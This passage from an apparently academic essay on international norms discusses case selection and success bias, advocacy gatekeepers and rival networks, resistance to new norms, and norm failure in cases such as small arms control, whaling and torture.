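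Geddes had already applied a similar rule when she tested part of Theda Skocpol's theory of revolution. Skocpol had argued that foreign military pressure set off the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions in societies with certain features, including self-governing peasant villages. Geddes listed nine Spanish-American countries that in her view had the necessary features, and looked for revolutions within twenty years of a lost war that brought invasion or loss of territory. Seven such defeats were not followed by a revolution, and one, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by the revolution of 1952. The revolutions in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 did not follow such a defeat.

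Geddes said this cast doubt on the link between military threat and revolution. Her figures also show why comparing rates is better than counting exceptions. One defeat in eight was followed by a revolution. If each of the nine countries had been independent for about 150 years, they had about sixty other twenty-year periods between them, with two revolutions, or about one in thirty. On this rough count, revolution was more common after defeat, though with only one such revolution the difference could easily be chance. Similarly, a long list of well-led campaigns that failed does not prove that leadership is useless, because badly led campaigns may have failed even more often.

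Applying the possibility rule takes judgement, because a researcher who decides after the fact that every failed norm was impossible will again have a sample of only successes. She could instead set a test that does not depend on the final result, such as whether at least one government had formally proposed the norm. A stricter test, such as whether the norm reached the agenda of a treaty conference, would make the list of cases easier to compile, but it would leave out campaigns that failed earlier and so raise the apparent success rate.

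*Negative Case Selection* adds that the rule works best for theories built on yes-or-no conditions, and less well for theories about probabilities. Theories about norms often fall into the second group, since a proposal may have had a slight chance of success, and a norm may win many signatures but little obedience.

The right negative cases also depend on the question. Collier and Mahoney use Alan Garfinkel's idea of a "contrast space", the set of alternatives that makes an outcome worth explaining. The negative cases are other weapons if the question is why land mines were banned when those weapons were not, but they are the governments that stayed out if the question is why some governments joined the ban. Collier and Mahoney also accept that a researcher may study only a narrow group of cases if she has good reason to think that causes differ outside it. A study of weapons bans, for example,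 need not include women's suffrage.

The safest way for a researcher to choose cases from a list of comparable proposals is to select them by the suspected cause and only then find out how they ended. King and colleagues recommend this because it leaves the outcome free to vary. In the invented example, she might take 20 proposed norms with strong entrepreneurs and 20 without. If norms with strong entrepreneurs succeed half the time and others almost never do, she should find about ten successes in the first group and probably none in the second.

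She could also compare the 20 successes with 20 failures drawn at random. This would show whether strong entrepreneurs were more common among the successes, but not the base rate of success, because half her cases are successes by design. With very few cases, a random draw is risky. King and colleagues imagine a researcher who can study only two of three cases, which have high, medium and low outcomes. A random draw will leave out the high or the low case two times out of three.

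How scholars choose cases can change their conclusions. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare rules for choosing cases, and found large differences in how reliably the rules led to valid conclusions about causes. Few scholars follow any such rule strictly. Gisselquist reports in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that political scientists commonly complain that the guidelines are impossibly difficult to follow, and that many admit they chose their cases largely for practical reasons.

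### Why failed norms are hard to count

The historical record holds more evidence of what survived than of what didn't. King and colleagues mention that some European scholars underrated early African art because much of it was made of wood, which rots, while stone sculpture elsewhere lasted. They also cite Charles Tilly's warning about histories of the state. Europe had some five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900, so a historian who compares France, Britain and Spain is studying only states that survived, when most did not. A norm that spread leaves behind treaties, official archives and often an organisation that preserves its own history, while a failed proposal may leave only a few pamphlets and a line in conference minutes.

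Campaigners also affect the count by choosing which contests to enter. King and colleagues describe the Liberal Party of New York, which often endorsed no candidate in districts where it expected to lose, so even a complete list of the districts where it did endorse one would overstate its support in the state. Similarly, if advocacy groups avoid causes that look hopeless, a complete list of campaigns will overstate the chance that an average grievance succeeds.

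The date of the count also affects which norms look like failures. Geddes criticized Albert Hirschman's argument that Chile was learning to control inflation because his figures ended in 1961, after two unusually good years, and inflation later rose again. A count of norms can similarly mislead if it ends before slow-spreading norms have succeeded. A researcher counting at the start of 1893, nearly 45 years after the Seneca Falls Convention, would have classed women's suffrage as a failure. She could instead give every norm the same period, say fifty years from its first formal proposal, and list more recent proposals as undecided.

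Knowing the outcome can also distort how a researcher describes the campaign. In retrospect, campaigners who won look skilful and well organised, and those who lost look weak. Suppose 162 of the 180 failures really had strong entrepreneurs, but the researcher marks 144 of them as weak because they lost. Only 18 failures would then be recorded as having strong entrepreneurs, and leadership would appear to make almost all the difference when it actually made none. She would do better to measure strength by what contemporaries could observe before the result, such as money, staff and access to ministers.

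A researcher who cannot count the failed norms can at least show how much her conclusion depends on their number. If 20 norms spread, the base rate of success is about 17 percent with 100 comparable failures, 10 percent with 180, and 2 percent with 980.

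## Who keeps a proposed norm from being adopted?

Counting failed norms would show how often campaigns fail, but not who stopped them. Some proposals never reach a government because the organisations best placed to promote them decline to. Others reach a negotiation, where the opponents are as well organised as the campaigners.

### Allies who decline

Advocacy organisations cannot take up every cause that deserves help. The political scientist Clifford Bob found that a small group of human rights organisations holds most of the field's staff, money, political access and credibility. Scholars call these organisations gatekeepers because their support largely determines whether an issue gets international attention. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch are the usual examples.

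Carpenter (2007), in *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks*, examined an issue that human rights groups had mostly left alone, the stigma against children born of wartime rape. She held focus groups with humanitarian practitioners and coded their comments for explanations other scholars had offered for why networks adopt issues. She concluded that adoption depends mainly on relations between issue networks, and less on what happens inside any one of them. For example, these children could concern specialists in both child protection and sexual violence, and each group might leave them to the other.

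A study of one neglected issue has the same weakness as a study of successes only, because practitioners might have raised similar doubts about issues they went on to adopt. Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* avoids this by comparing three campaigns that fared differently. As she explained on Duck of Minerva, the campaigns sought compensation for civilians harmed in war, an end to infant male circumcision and a ban on autonomous weapons. Only the last became a full global campaign. Norm entrepreneurs had long championed all three causes, so the presence of committed campaigners cannot explain the difference.

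Marla Ruzicka, an American aid worker, began the compensation campaign, and the organisation CIVIC continued it after her death. The laws of war permit attacks that kill some civilians if the harm is not excessive for the military gain, and do not require the attacker to pay the victims' families. CIVIC wanted armies to make "amends" anyway. Carpenter followed the group from 2007 to 2011 as it lobbied governments, generals, diplomats and the larger humanitarian organisations.

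According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, Carpenter found that gatekeepers prefer issues with an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a credible solution and emotional appeal. They also want a new issue to differ from their existing ones, but not too much. CIVIC could point to victims and a solution, but a soldier who has obeyed the law is not an obviously guilty perpetrator.

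The campaign against infant male circumcision had a similar difficulty, because the people it accused were parents. Amnesty International found the issue hard to adopt without medical proof of harm. The World Health Organization and the UN's AIDS programme were promoting male circumcision to slow the spread of HIV. The issue also competed with female genital mutilation, which most people in the network considered far graver. Campaigners against female genital mutilation had gained support partly by separating it from male circumcision, so they had good reason not to link the two again.

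Finnemore and Sikkink expected norms that protect vulnerable people from bodily harm to spread especially well. Newborns are as vulnerable as anyone, yet the proposed norm against circumcising them won almost no support from the leading organisations. The hypothesis may still hold on average, but this case shows that a cause can seem to fit the category and still fail if the gatekeepers do not accept that the harm is serious.

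Carpenter concludes that, in general, an issue's merit matters less than its ties to other issues and to the organisations at the centre of the network. The circumcision case only partly supports this, because doubt about medical harm is a doubt about merit, and an organisation could decline the issue for that reason alone. But Amnesty has to rely on health bodies to judge medical harm, and when the most authoritative of them is promoting the procedure, an outside observer cannot easily tell whether the issue failed on its merits or because of its place in the network. A better test would compare two issues with similar evidence of harm, only one of which conflicted with a gatekeeper's existing work.

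In later focus groups, which Carpenter and three colleagues reported in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), practitioners also gave the content of an issue more weight than the short version of the argument suggests. They named five kinds of influence: the campaigner, the organisation considering the issue, the wider political situation, the issue itself and relations within the network. When they discussed specific proposals, they most consistently mentioned the issue itself and network relations. Carpenter and her colleagues argued that network relations shape how practitioners see an issue's qualities. That is plausible, but focus groups can only record the reasons that practitioners are aware of and willing to give.

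Researchers also study these networks by collecting the links between organisations' websites and treating the most linked-to organisations as central. This avoids relying on what people say about their own influence. However, a link shows only that one organisation thought another worth pointing to, not who asked for help or who refused it.

### Careers and timing

The review mainly criticised *"Lost" Causes* for neglecting the personal interests of the people who make these decisions. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) focus on those interests in *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'*. They argue that a small group of professional campaigners, who move between organisations and know one another well, decides much of what the disarmament movement works on. These campaigners have spent years learning the relevant law, diplomatic procedure and campaign methods, and when one campaign ends they look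 for another that needs the same skills.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen tested this on six campaigns, which opposed land mines, cluster munitions, small arms, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons in populated areas and autonomous weapons. They combined website links with interviews, campaign documents and the career histories that campaigners posted online. The same organisations and individuals repeatedly appeared on the steering committees, including some with little experience of the weapon in question.

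They also found that gatekeepers often followed others. Six organisations formed the steering committee of the land mine campaign in October 1992, but the International Committee of the Red Cross did not endorse a ban until February 1994. Human Rights Watch, one of the six, at first opposed a ban on cluster munitions and wanted a moratorium. Carpenter found that explosive weapons had no salience in the disarmament network in 2009. Richard Moyes, who had worked on the cluster munitions campaign, could not interest his employer in explosive weapons, so in 2011 he and a colleague founded the organisation Article 36 and built a coalition through their contacts to campaign on the issue.

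If this is right, a gatekeeper's refusal need not be final. Large organisations may even join a campaign they doubted, because they fear that others will otherwise decide how to present the issue. But the study covered the six most prominent disarmament campaigns of the previous 25 years, all of which had been launched, so it could not have included a proposal that gatekeepers had blocked. It is good evidence that gatekeepers can be bypassed, but not of how often this happens.

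The two accounts agree that a serious harm may get little attention if the people affected have no supporters in the network. They differ over who those supporters need to be. On Carpenter's account a campaigner needs the support of a central organisation, while on Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's she may do just as well with a few experienced people who can change employers. The big organisations may also have lost power since Carpenter did her research. According to E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar*, which introduces a 2022 book on advocacy, global changes have left Northern organisations with less influence on policymakers and less access to partners in the global South.

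Allies can also harm a cause by adopting it too readily. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found that some organisations launched campaigns without enough money or government support, to control the issue before anyone else did. Laura Boillot, who coordinated the explosive weapons campaign, told them that running three weapons campaigns at once had left all three short of funds and attention. Anyone who counts these campaigns as failed norms should therefore check how many of the listed organisations assigned staff to them, since an organisation may lend its name to a steering committee and do little else.

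### The advantages of defending the status quo

Once a proposed norm reaches governments, the people who prefer the existing norm have to decide whether to fight the proposal. Bloomfield calls people who defend an entrenched norm against a challenger "norm antipreneurs". A norm is entrenched if treaties and official procedures protect it, or if states have followed it for a very long time.

In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Bloomfield argues that defenders of an existing norm have two chances to win. Campaigners must first persuade others that the norm causes a moral problem, and then that their proposed norm would solve it, so defenders can deny the problem and, if that fails, attack the solution. In a hypothetical campaign with an even chance of winning each argument, and with the two independent, campaigners would win both only a quarter of the time.

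Bloomfield draws on Legro's work to explain why each argument is hard to win. People usually favour the status quo and tolerate an idea that works badly, as long as it does not fail catastrophically. Even after such a failure, the old idea tends to survive unless a credible alternative with some support is already available. A new norm is untried, so opponents can call its supporters naive. Change also puts at risk what governments have invested in existing arrangements.

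International organisations give defenders further ways to resist. Most protect sovereignty by requiring consensus, a large majority or the absence of a veto for any change. Courts usually need a government's consent, which it can withhold to prevent a ruling that would strengthen a new norm. Bloomfield compares these rules to a multiplier, because they let even fairly weak states block a proposal they could never have defeated by pressure alone.

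His main example is the responsibility to protect. Before the 2005 UN World Summit, the norm's supporters wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to use their vetoes only when their vital interests were at stake. They also suggested that members should at least state their position before a vote. Both proposals failed early in the negotiations.

Opponents continued to resist the responsibility to protect through UN committees and budgets. In 2007 a UN mission criticized Sudan's conduct in Darfur in language close to the doctrine's. Sudan rallied the Arab and Asian groups on the Human Rights Council to block discussion of the report, and the Council convened another group, whose report did not mention the doctrine. China argued that the Security Council should not invoke the doctrine while the General Assembly was still discussing what it meant. When Secretary-General Ban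 Ki-moon asked for a special adviser on the subject and more money for related work, opponents on the General Assembly's budget committee delayed his request until 2010.

None of these moves required anyone to defend atrocities. Sudan and China could appeal to procedure, so an outsider who looked only for open moral arguments would have missed much of the resistance. But Ban did get his money, and the Security Council eventually passed a resolution on Darfur that used similar language. Bloomfield's examples are good evidence that defenders can delay a norm, but weaker evidence of how often delayed norms fail.

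The intervention in Libya shows how quickly the advantage can change. In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi threatened the rebellious city of Benghazi, and governments that disliked the doctrine found it hard to oppose action. The Security Council authorized force, and when his government fell, supporters celebrated the intervention as a decisive precedent. Then a mob killed Gaddafi, militias fought over the country, and more than a dozen states accused NATO of using the doctrine as cover for regime change. Bloomfield thinks this is largely why there was no similar intervention in Syria. But he may be giving Libya too much weight, because Russia and China had long been sceptical of the doctrine and both could veto an intervention.

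Some participants in such a dispute accept the need for a norm but want a different version of it. Bloomfield calls Brazil a competitor entrepreneur for taking this position. After the intervention in Libya, Brazil proposed a "responsibility while protecting", meant to refine the "responsibility to protect" doctrine. Brazil dropped the proposal after fierce opposition.

A creative resister, in Bloomfield's terms, wants to keep the existing norm but concedes a little, either because it has to or because the campaigners have partly persuaded it. His example comes from Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn's research on finance after the 2008 crisis. Large banks fought new regulation outright, while accounting firms and credit rating agencies promoted ethical and environmental investment products. The resulting reforms adjusted the old system of market self-regulation without replacing it.

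These roles help researchers avoid counting every concession as a victory for the campaign. But they are hard to assign, because a creative resister and a partly convinced supporter may do the same thing. Bloomfield admits that Campbell-Verduyn's evidence does not show which of the two the financial firms were. The roles are also temporary, since campaigners who win become defenders of the status quo, as opponents of whaling did after 1982. They then gain the advantages their opponents once had.

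### Rival networks and the fight over small arms

Bob thinks the two sides are more alike than Bloomfield suggests. Bob (2010) pointed out in *Packing heat* that the human rights and environmental groups in most studies knew that other activists opposed them, though scholars had largely ignored these opponents. His book *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics* (2012) followed two such conflicts, over gay rights and gun control.

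In Bob's account, both sides build coalitions, look for a sympathetic forum, try to win over members of the other side and attack their opponents' reputations. When one side presents a problem persuasively, the other attacks that presentation. A network that loses in one country can continue elsewhere, and Bob said in Duquesne University's *When Right and Left Collide* that the groups he studied do this. For example, conservative Christians from the West worked with Muslim governments against gay rights, and American gun groups were active in Brazil as well as at the UN.

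The campaign to control small arms, such as pistols, rifles and light machine guns, is Bob's best example of one that met an organised rival. It started well. In October 1998, less than a year after governments signed the treaty banning land mines, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Oxfam and others founded the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA). They modelled it on the land mine campaign, which several of them had also worked on.

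Members of the small arms campaign disagreed about what the problem was. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty wanted to stress human rights and the laws of war, Oxfam preferred to speak of development, and other groups emphasized preventing conflict. The land mine campaign had a single demand, a total ban, but the small arms campaign could not demand the same for rifles because every army and police force uses them.

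The Small Arms Survey (2002), a yearbook produced by researchers in Geneva, gives a detailed account of the small arms negotiations, which took place at the UN. Land mine campaigners and friendly governments had earlier left the UN process because they felt it had failed them. UN officials, and states that relied on the organisation, were determined to prevent a repeat by keeping small arms inside it. The venue mattered because the UN conference worked by consensus, so any determined government could block a proposal.

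Suppose that 190 governments must adopt a proposal by consensus, and that each independently has only a 1 percent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about 15 percent, although the same proposal would pass almost any majority vote. Real governments do not decide independently, and those with objections often give way, but a proposal with broad support can still easily fail under consensus.

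The first draft of the agreement, in December 2000, ran to 18 pages and covered civilian gun ownership and openness about the arms trade as well as smuggling. The United States and other governments objected to many of its provisions. The second draft, two months later, left out much of what seemed too controversial for consensus. By the end of the last preparatory meeting, in March 2001, delegates had agreed on about 60 percent of the text. They then argued for two weeks in New York and finished at about six in the morning on 21 July.

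The result was a Programme of Action against the illicit trade. Governments promised to control exports, keep better track of their own weapons and help disarm former fighters. According to the Small Arms Survey, they did not agree to regulate civilian ownership, stop supplying armed groups outside government control, adopt specific criteria for exports or negotiate treaties on arms brokers and on marking and tracing weapons. IANSA's coordinator said the plan had sunk to "the lowest common denominator", and Human Rights Watch called it a "Program of Inaction".

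In *Shootout at United Nations Plaza*, Bob (2012) assigns much of the responsibility to the National Rifle Association and an international federation of shooting groups. Their representatives sat on the American delegation. They also argued on moral grounds that people need guns to protect their lives, so gun control threatens the most basic human right. In *The U.N. Small Arms Conference*, Kopel (2003), an American advocate of gun rights, applied this argument to the dispute over armed groups. Kopel argued that some of these groups might be oppressed people resisting a tyrant, and that a ban on supplying them would help the tyrant.

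IANSA, which brought together some 300 organisations, was the larger side. *Bypassing U.S. Voters*, an article hostile to the campaign, reports that on the day set aside for speeches, IANSA's side had two hours and supporters of gun rights had half an hour. But the supporters of gun rights needed the agreement of only one powerful government, because IANSA had to persuade every government.

It is harder to say whether the gun groups changed the outcome. *Score One for Bush* (Kopel 2001) gave the credit to the new administration of George W. Bush. However, the United States had objected to allowing sales only to governments before Bush took office. In November 2000, European and North American governments deleted a paragraph on this from a regional agreement because the United States would not accept it. The change of president therefore cannot explain the objection, though the gun lobby could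 have influenced the previous administration too.

Many other governments had their own reasons to resist. They regarded making and buying weapons as part of national defence, and did not want a conference on smuggling to restrict the legal trade. Latin American governments wanted to concentrate on criminal trafficking. China blocked a joint statement by South East Asian governments and their partners. African governments asked suppliers outside the continent to sell only to governments and licensed traders, but did not impose this rule on themselves. Even South Africa, which was about to adopt binding rules with its neighbours, declined to support similar European proposals at the UN.

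The United States might therefore have accepted more without the gun lobby, but the agreement might still have been weak. Bob's evidence shows that an organised opponent had access to the American delegation and got much of what it wanted. To show that the lobby decided the outcome, a researcher would need the delegation's internal records, or a comparable proposal that the gun groups ignored but other governments still had reason to resist.

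The opponents also influenced the campaigners' own side. Human Rights Watch grew wary of seeking a ban on small arms transfers because of the likely political damage in the United States. Amnesty and Oxfam went ahead without it, and in 2003 they formed a new coalition to demand an arms trade treaty. Researchers who study only gatekeepers might record this as caution by an ally, and those who study opponents might miss it because the pressure worked before formal negotiations began.

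In 2006 IANSA tried to use a review conference to present small arms as a "global crisis", but the conference ended without an agreed final document. In 2013 the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers but leaves ownership inside each country to national law. A researcher would probably have listed the campaign as a failure in 2001 or 2006, but would have had to call it a partial success by 2013.

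The failure was partial even in 2001. Small Arms Survey's *Moving from Words to Action* (2003) notes how many commitments governments made in the Programme of Action, although people disagreed about what those commitments amounted to. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *The regulation of civilian ownership and use of small arms* (2005), most governments already restricted private gun ownership, and at least twelve had significantly tightened their laws in the previous decade. Governments that would not accept an international rule on civilian guns could still adopt strict rules at home.

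Bloomfield doubts that Bob's model applies everywhere. He points out that neither gun control nor sexuality had strong international rules to defend, which may be why the two sides looked so alike. He thinks defenders of a well-established norm have tools that challengers lack. The small arms case partly fits both accounts. The two networks used similar methods, but the consensus rule and the long-standing right of states to buy arms favoured the side that wanted less change.

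### Answering a moral accusation

Opponents of a new norm can justify disobeying it by appealing to another norm that their audience also accepts, so they do not have to admit that they are in the wrong. Scholars call this counter-framing.

Critics of global labour standards did this in the campaign Payne studied, by calling the standards protectionist and imperialist. In 1996 trade ministers meeting in Singapore rejected the use of labour standards for protectionist purposes and left the subject to the International Labour Organization, which cannot impose trade sanctions.

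The critics could oppose the proposal without defending the mistreatment of workers. They shifted the dispute from how factories treat their workers to how rich countries treat poor ones, which made the campaigners' own governments look like the offenders. The charge also had some merit, because unions in rich countries did stand to gain if their foreign competitors' costs rose. But as in the small arms case, opponents had a strong interest as well as a good argument. Governments that depended on cheap exports might have blocked the proposal even without a principle to justify it.

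A campaign that relies on shame faces a further difficulty, because its targets can choose how to respond. *Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) applied the sociologist Erving Goffman's ideas about stigma to states and distinguished three responses. A government may accept the stigma and try to become normal again, as West Germany did after the Second World War. It may deny that the label fits, or it may take pride in the label and accuse its critics in return.

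Austria is her example of denial. In 2000 the far-right Freedom Party joined its government, and the other fourteen members of the European Union cut back their bilateral contacts with the country. Austrian leaders insisted that their country was a normal European democracy and that the measures were unjust. The fourteen lifted the measures after about seven months, with the Freedom Party still in office. Austria never disputed the values the others had invoked, so the norm may have remained intact even though the attempt to punish Austria achieved little.

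Shaming a government works badly when another audience is ready to admire its defiance. When the United States stigmatized Cuba, Cuba treated American hostility as proof of its independence and presented the United States as the real offender. Many other governments agreed at least in part, and the UN General Assembly has repeatedly voted against the American embargo by large majorities.

Adler-Nissen chose these countries because they illustrate different responses, so we cannot infer from them how common each response is. The countries also differ in many other ways. Germany had lost a war and was under occupation, while Cuba had a superpower ally for the first three decades of its revolution. Still, a proposed norm may fail because its targets reject the accusation, and loud condemnation may even help them if it makes defiance popular at home.

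### What is left of the norm entrepreneur

These studies suggest that individual campaigners have a good deal of influence, though mostly at an early stage. Without Ruzicka there might have been no campaign for war victims, and without Moyes and his colleagues a campaign on explosive weapons might have started years later. Such people can decide which problem others work on and what to ask governments to do. They seem to have much less influence over what governments then agree to, especially where one objection is enough to stop a proposal.

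Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also found that the central people in their study stood out more for their contacts and access than for long commitment to campaigning on a particular weapon. These people may still have been sincere, since someone can care about both civilians and her next job. But a passionate newcomer may lack the contacts and access that matter most to a campaigner's effectiveness.

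Organised opposition makes the effect of campaigners hard to measure. In an invented example, a proposal has a 30 percent chance of adoption when neither side organises. Strong campaigners raise that chance by 20 percentage points, and strong opponents lower it by 20. If every strong campaign provokes equally strong opposition, proposals with strong campaigns will succeed 30 percent of the time, as often as proposals with no campaign. A researcher who ignored the opponents would wrongly conclude that campaigning has no effect. If the campaigners gave up while their opponents stayed organised, the proposal's chance would fall to 10 percent.

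Campaigners can sometimes improve their chances by choosing where to negotiate. The land mine campaign left the UN's consensus process and got its treaty, while the small arms campaign stayed and got a weaker agreement. The comparison is imperfect, because armies can give up land mines far more easily than rifles. Leaving also allows states that would have blocked the agreement to stay outside it. How much their absence matters depends on the norm, which cannot achieve its purpose without the states that Finnemore and Sikkink call critical.

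## Why do adopted norms fail in practice or lose their force?

Governments that have accepted a norm may still break it when it becomes burdensome, interpret it to suit themselves, or leave the treaty that contains it. Legro, one of the first critics of success bias, compared three interwar limits on warfare that fared very differently in the Second World War.

### Three prohibitions in one war

Under a 1936 protocol, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the passengers and crew were in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States all accepted this rule. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but the United States and Japan had signed without ratifying, and many other governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. No treaty specifically limited aerial bombing. A commission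 of jurists drafted rules in 1923 to protect civilians from it, but no government ratified them.

Legro asked which of these limits governments should have obeyed best if they obey stronger norms better. He measured a norm's strength by its specificity (how clearly it defines what it forbids), its durability (how long it has existed and how well it has withstood violations) and its concordance (how widely governments accept it, judging by their treaties and diplomatic statements). On these measures the submarine rules were the strongest and the bombing rules the weakest, with the chemical weapons rules in between.

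The war produced a different order. A German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, and Germany dropped its remaining restrictions on submarine warfare over the following year. Britain and Germany mostly avoided bombing each other's cities until the spring and summer of 1940, then bombed them on a huge scale. Neither used gas in battle against the other, even when Germany was close to defeat.

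Legro argued that military organizational culture, meaning the beliefs within an armed service about how it ought to fight, explained this better than the strength of the norms. A service that regards a weapon as central to its work will resist limits on it, while a service that dislikes the weapon will help keep the limits in place. Britain's navy had built itself around the battleship and had given little thought to attacking trade with submarines, and Britain kept to the submarine rules longer than Germany did. The Royal Air Force was more committed to bombing the enemy's homeland than the German air force, which had prepared mainly to support the army. Most European armies considered gas clumsy and had made few plans to start using it.

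Legro did not conclude that norms were irrelevant. At the start of the war, Germany limited its submarine attacks partly because sinking passenger ships might bring neutral countries into the war, as it had helped to do in 1917. The norm influenced German conduct for a time because German leaders expected other countries to react if they violated it, but they gave up that restraint when they thought the disadvantages were too great.

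The limits held only between certain enemies, which is a problem for his comparison. Germany bombed Warsaw heavily in September 1939, and Japan used gas in China. Neither Poland nor China could retaliate in kind, so fear of retaliation may explain much of the restraint elsewhere. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain and Germany bombed each other even though both could retaliate.

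The cultural explanation fits the American navy poorly. Its officers also prized battleships, yet the navy ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Britain's dislike of gas also fell short of a firm refusal to use it. When Britain expected an invasion in 1940, its commanders planned to use mustard gas on the landing beaches. The plan was never tested because Germany did not invade.

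Culture and norms are also hard to separate. An army that expects governments to forbid gas has less reason to train with it, and will probably come to regard it as useless. If the ban helped create the army's dislike of gas, Legro credited culture with part of the norm's effect. A researcher could test this by checking whether officers disliked gas before the ban, and whether services in countries that rejected the ban disliked gas less.

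The ranking also depends on judgement. Germany had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, so another scholar might have given the submarine rules a low score for durability. Three norms can be ranked in only six orders, so any theory has a one in six chance of predicting the right order by luck. Legro's comparison of countries adds evidence, but the test is still small. His study does give good reason to doubt that a clear, widely accepted rule will restrain a military service committed to the weapon.

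### A whaling ban without the whalers

Most governments adopted a norm against commercial whaling, but the governments it was aimed at did not. Under a 1946 treaty, the International Whaling Commission limits how many whales its members may kill. Whaling states dominated the commission for decades, and by the 1960s they set quotas so high that hunters sometimes could not fill them. *Almost Saving Whales* (2012) describes how states opposed to whaling then joined to change the majority. In 1982 the members voted to set every commercial catch limit at zero, and this moratorium took effect in 1986.

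The vote on the commercial whaling moratorium needed a three-quarters majority, but the treaty let any government exempt itself from a new rule by lodging an objection. It also allowed governments to issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Norway continued to hunt under an objection and Japan under research permits, so both could say they were obeying the law.

*The roles of activist NGOs in the development and transformation of IWC* (Sakaguchi, 2013) reports that six countries, unlike Japan, Norway and Iceland, gave up whaling under threat of American sanctions. Those six would appear on a list of states that had adopted the norm against whaling, but giving it up under threat doesn't show whether they had come to think it wrong.

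Bailey (2008) used the life cycle model to explain why the whaling moratorium had failed to become institutionalized as a norm. The first of the five causes she found was the norm's ambiguity. The commission had introduced the moratorium as a temporary measure while whale stocks recovered and biologists worked out sustainable limits, but many supporters understood it as a permanent ban on moral grounds. Once some stocks had recovered, the two versions implied opposite policies.

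The norm also lacked a supporting "epistemic community", a network of experts who agree on the facts and can advise governments with authority. It conflicted with other powerful norms, and the leading anti-whaling states lost prestige relative to the whaling states. Finally, campaigners failed to win over the public in the main whaling countries, and foreign pressure strengthened the people who wanted to continue whaling. Bailey called this a "counter-boomerang effect", after scholars' use of "boomerang" for cases where campaigners who cannot influence their own government get foreigners to put pressure on it.

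Sakaguchi's account of the whaling moratorium supports the last point. Anti-whaling campaigners spread their norm through most Western countries from the early 1970s, but did not put effort into persuading people in the countries that favoured whaling. He calls the moratorium "a qualified success at best or a counterproductive failure" from the campaigners' own point of view.

Bailey gives five plausible causes for a single outcome, and one case cannot show which mattered most. The decline in prestige is especially hard to test, because a government that other countries successfully defy will seem to have lost prestige for that very reason. A comparison with a similar ban that did take hold would help. The same treaty system allows a partial comparison, since the six countries that gave in and the three that did not faced the same ambiguous rule. Ambiguity therefore cannot explain why the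 two groups differed, though it may have given the three better excuses.

The moratorium looks more successful when judged by the number of whales killed. Hunters killed about 66,000 in 1961 and 386 in 1989, according to the official figures in *Almost Saving Whales*, before the number rose to about 2,000 in 2008. The moratorium did not cause the whole fall, because many stocks had collapsed from overhunting long before it began and the commission had already been cutting quotas. But whaling had become a small and heavily subsidized industry, and few governments still defended it.

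A failed compromise in 2010 shows that supporters of the norm against whaling cared about more than the number of whales killed. After three years of talks, negotiators proposed to allow some commercial whaling in exchange for lower catches and an end to the exemptions. The plan might have cut the yearly kill from around 2,000 to fewer than 1,000. Anti-whaling groups opposed it because it would have made commercial whaling legal again, and pro-whaling groups objected to a new sanctuary in the South Atlantic. *Almost Saving Whales* concludes that the ban had become indivisible. The anti-whaling groups' opposition was not obviously a mistake, since a norm against killing whales may be hard to defend after its supporters have agreed to a quota.

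Since then the parties have moved further apart in law, though not always in practice. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic hunt did not qualify as scientific research. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed openly commercial whaling, but it stopped hunting in the Antarctic and now kills a few hundred whales a year in its own waters, compared with roughly 1,000 a year in the 2000s. Judging the norm by treaty membership would therefore count Japan's departure as a defeat, even though Japan now kills fewer whales.

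Japan added fin whales, the second-largest species, to its commercial hunt in 2024. At the end of that year Iceland's government issued whaling licences valid for five years, and Norway kept setting itself a quota of more than 1,000 minke whales a year, although its hunters caught far fewer. Nearly forty years after the moratorium began, members of the International Whaling Commission still disagree about what the treaty is for. *Business As Normal Or As Normalised* (2023) describes a resolution that called for the "normalisation" of the commission and complained that refusing all commercial whaling in principle, even if sustainable, was contrary to the treaty's purpose.

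### Torture after 2001

The conduct of the United States after September 2001 is a better example of norm regress than whaling, because whaling states had never accepted the norm against whaling, while the United States had helped to write the norm against torture. It had worked to make the prohibition more precise, ratified the UN convention against torture in 1994, and told a UN committee in 1999 that no exceptional circumstances could justify torture.

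*Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) describes how the George W. Bush administration weakened the US position against torture in 2002 and 2003 with three legal arguments. Its lawyers maintained that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the war in Afghanistan, defined torture so narrowly that the definition excluded the interrogators' preferred methods, and claimed that the president could override the law. The Central Intelligence Agency held at least 119 people in a secret programme, with help from about forty foreign governments. Officials continued to say publicly that the United States did not torture.

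In *Norm regress*, the thesis that preceded his 2009 article, McKeown (2007) called these officials "norm revisionists". He argued that they had presented torture as a necessary tool of counterterrorism until many Americans accepted it as useful and legitimate. He warned that further torture by liberal states might cause an international crisis for the norm against torture.

McKeown compared the administration's tactics with the campaign against land mines. The campaigners had reframed a military question as a humanitarian one, and the administration did the reverse, making a humanitarian question a matter of security again. If he is right, framing, which is a tool for creating norms in the life cycle model, works just as well for undoing them.

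On the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that McKeown relied heavily on the indifference of the American public. She also questioned his idea that a violation does the most damage when the violator has moral authority, since a respected government that tortures may lose its own authority and leave the norm intact. Carpenter added that if McKeown was right that openly claiming a right to break a rule does more harm than breaking it and denying it, activists who force a government to state its policy may make things worse.

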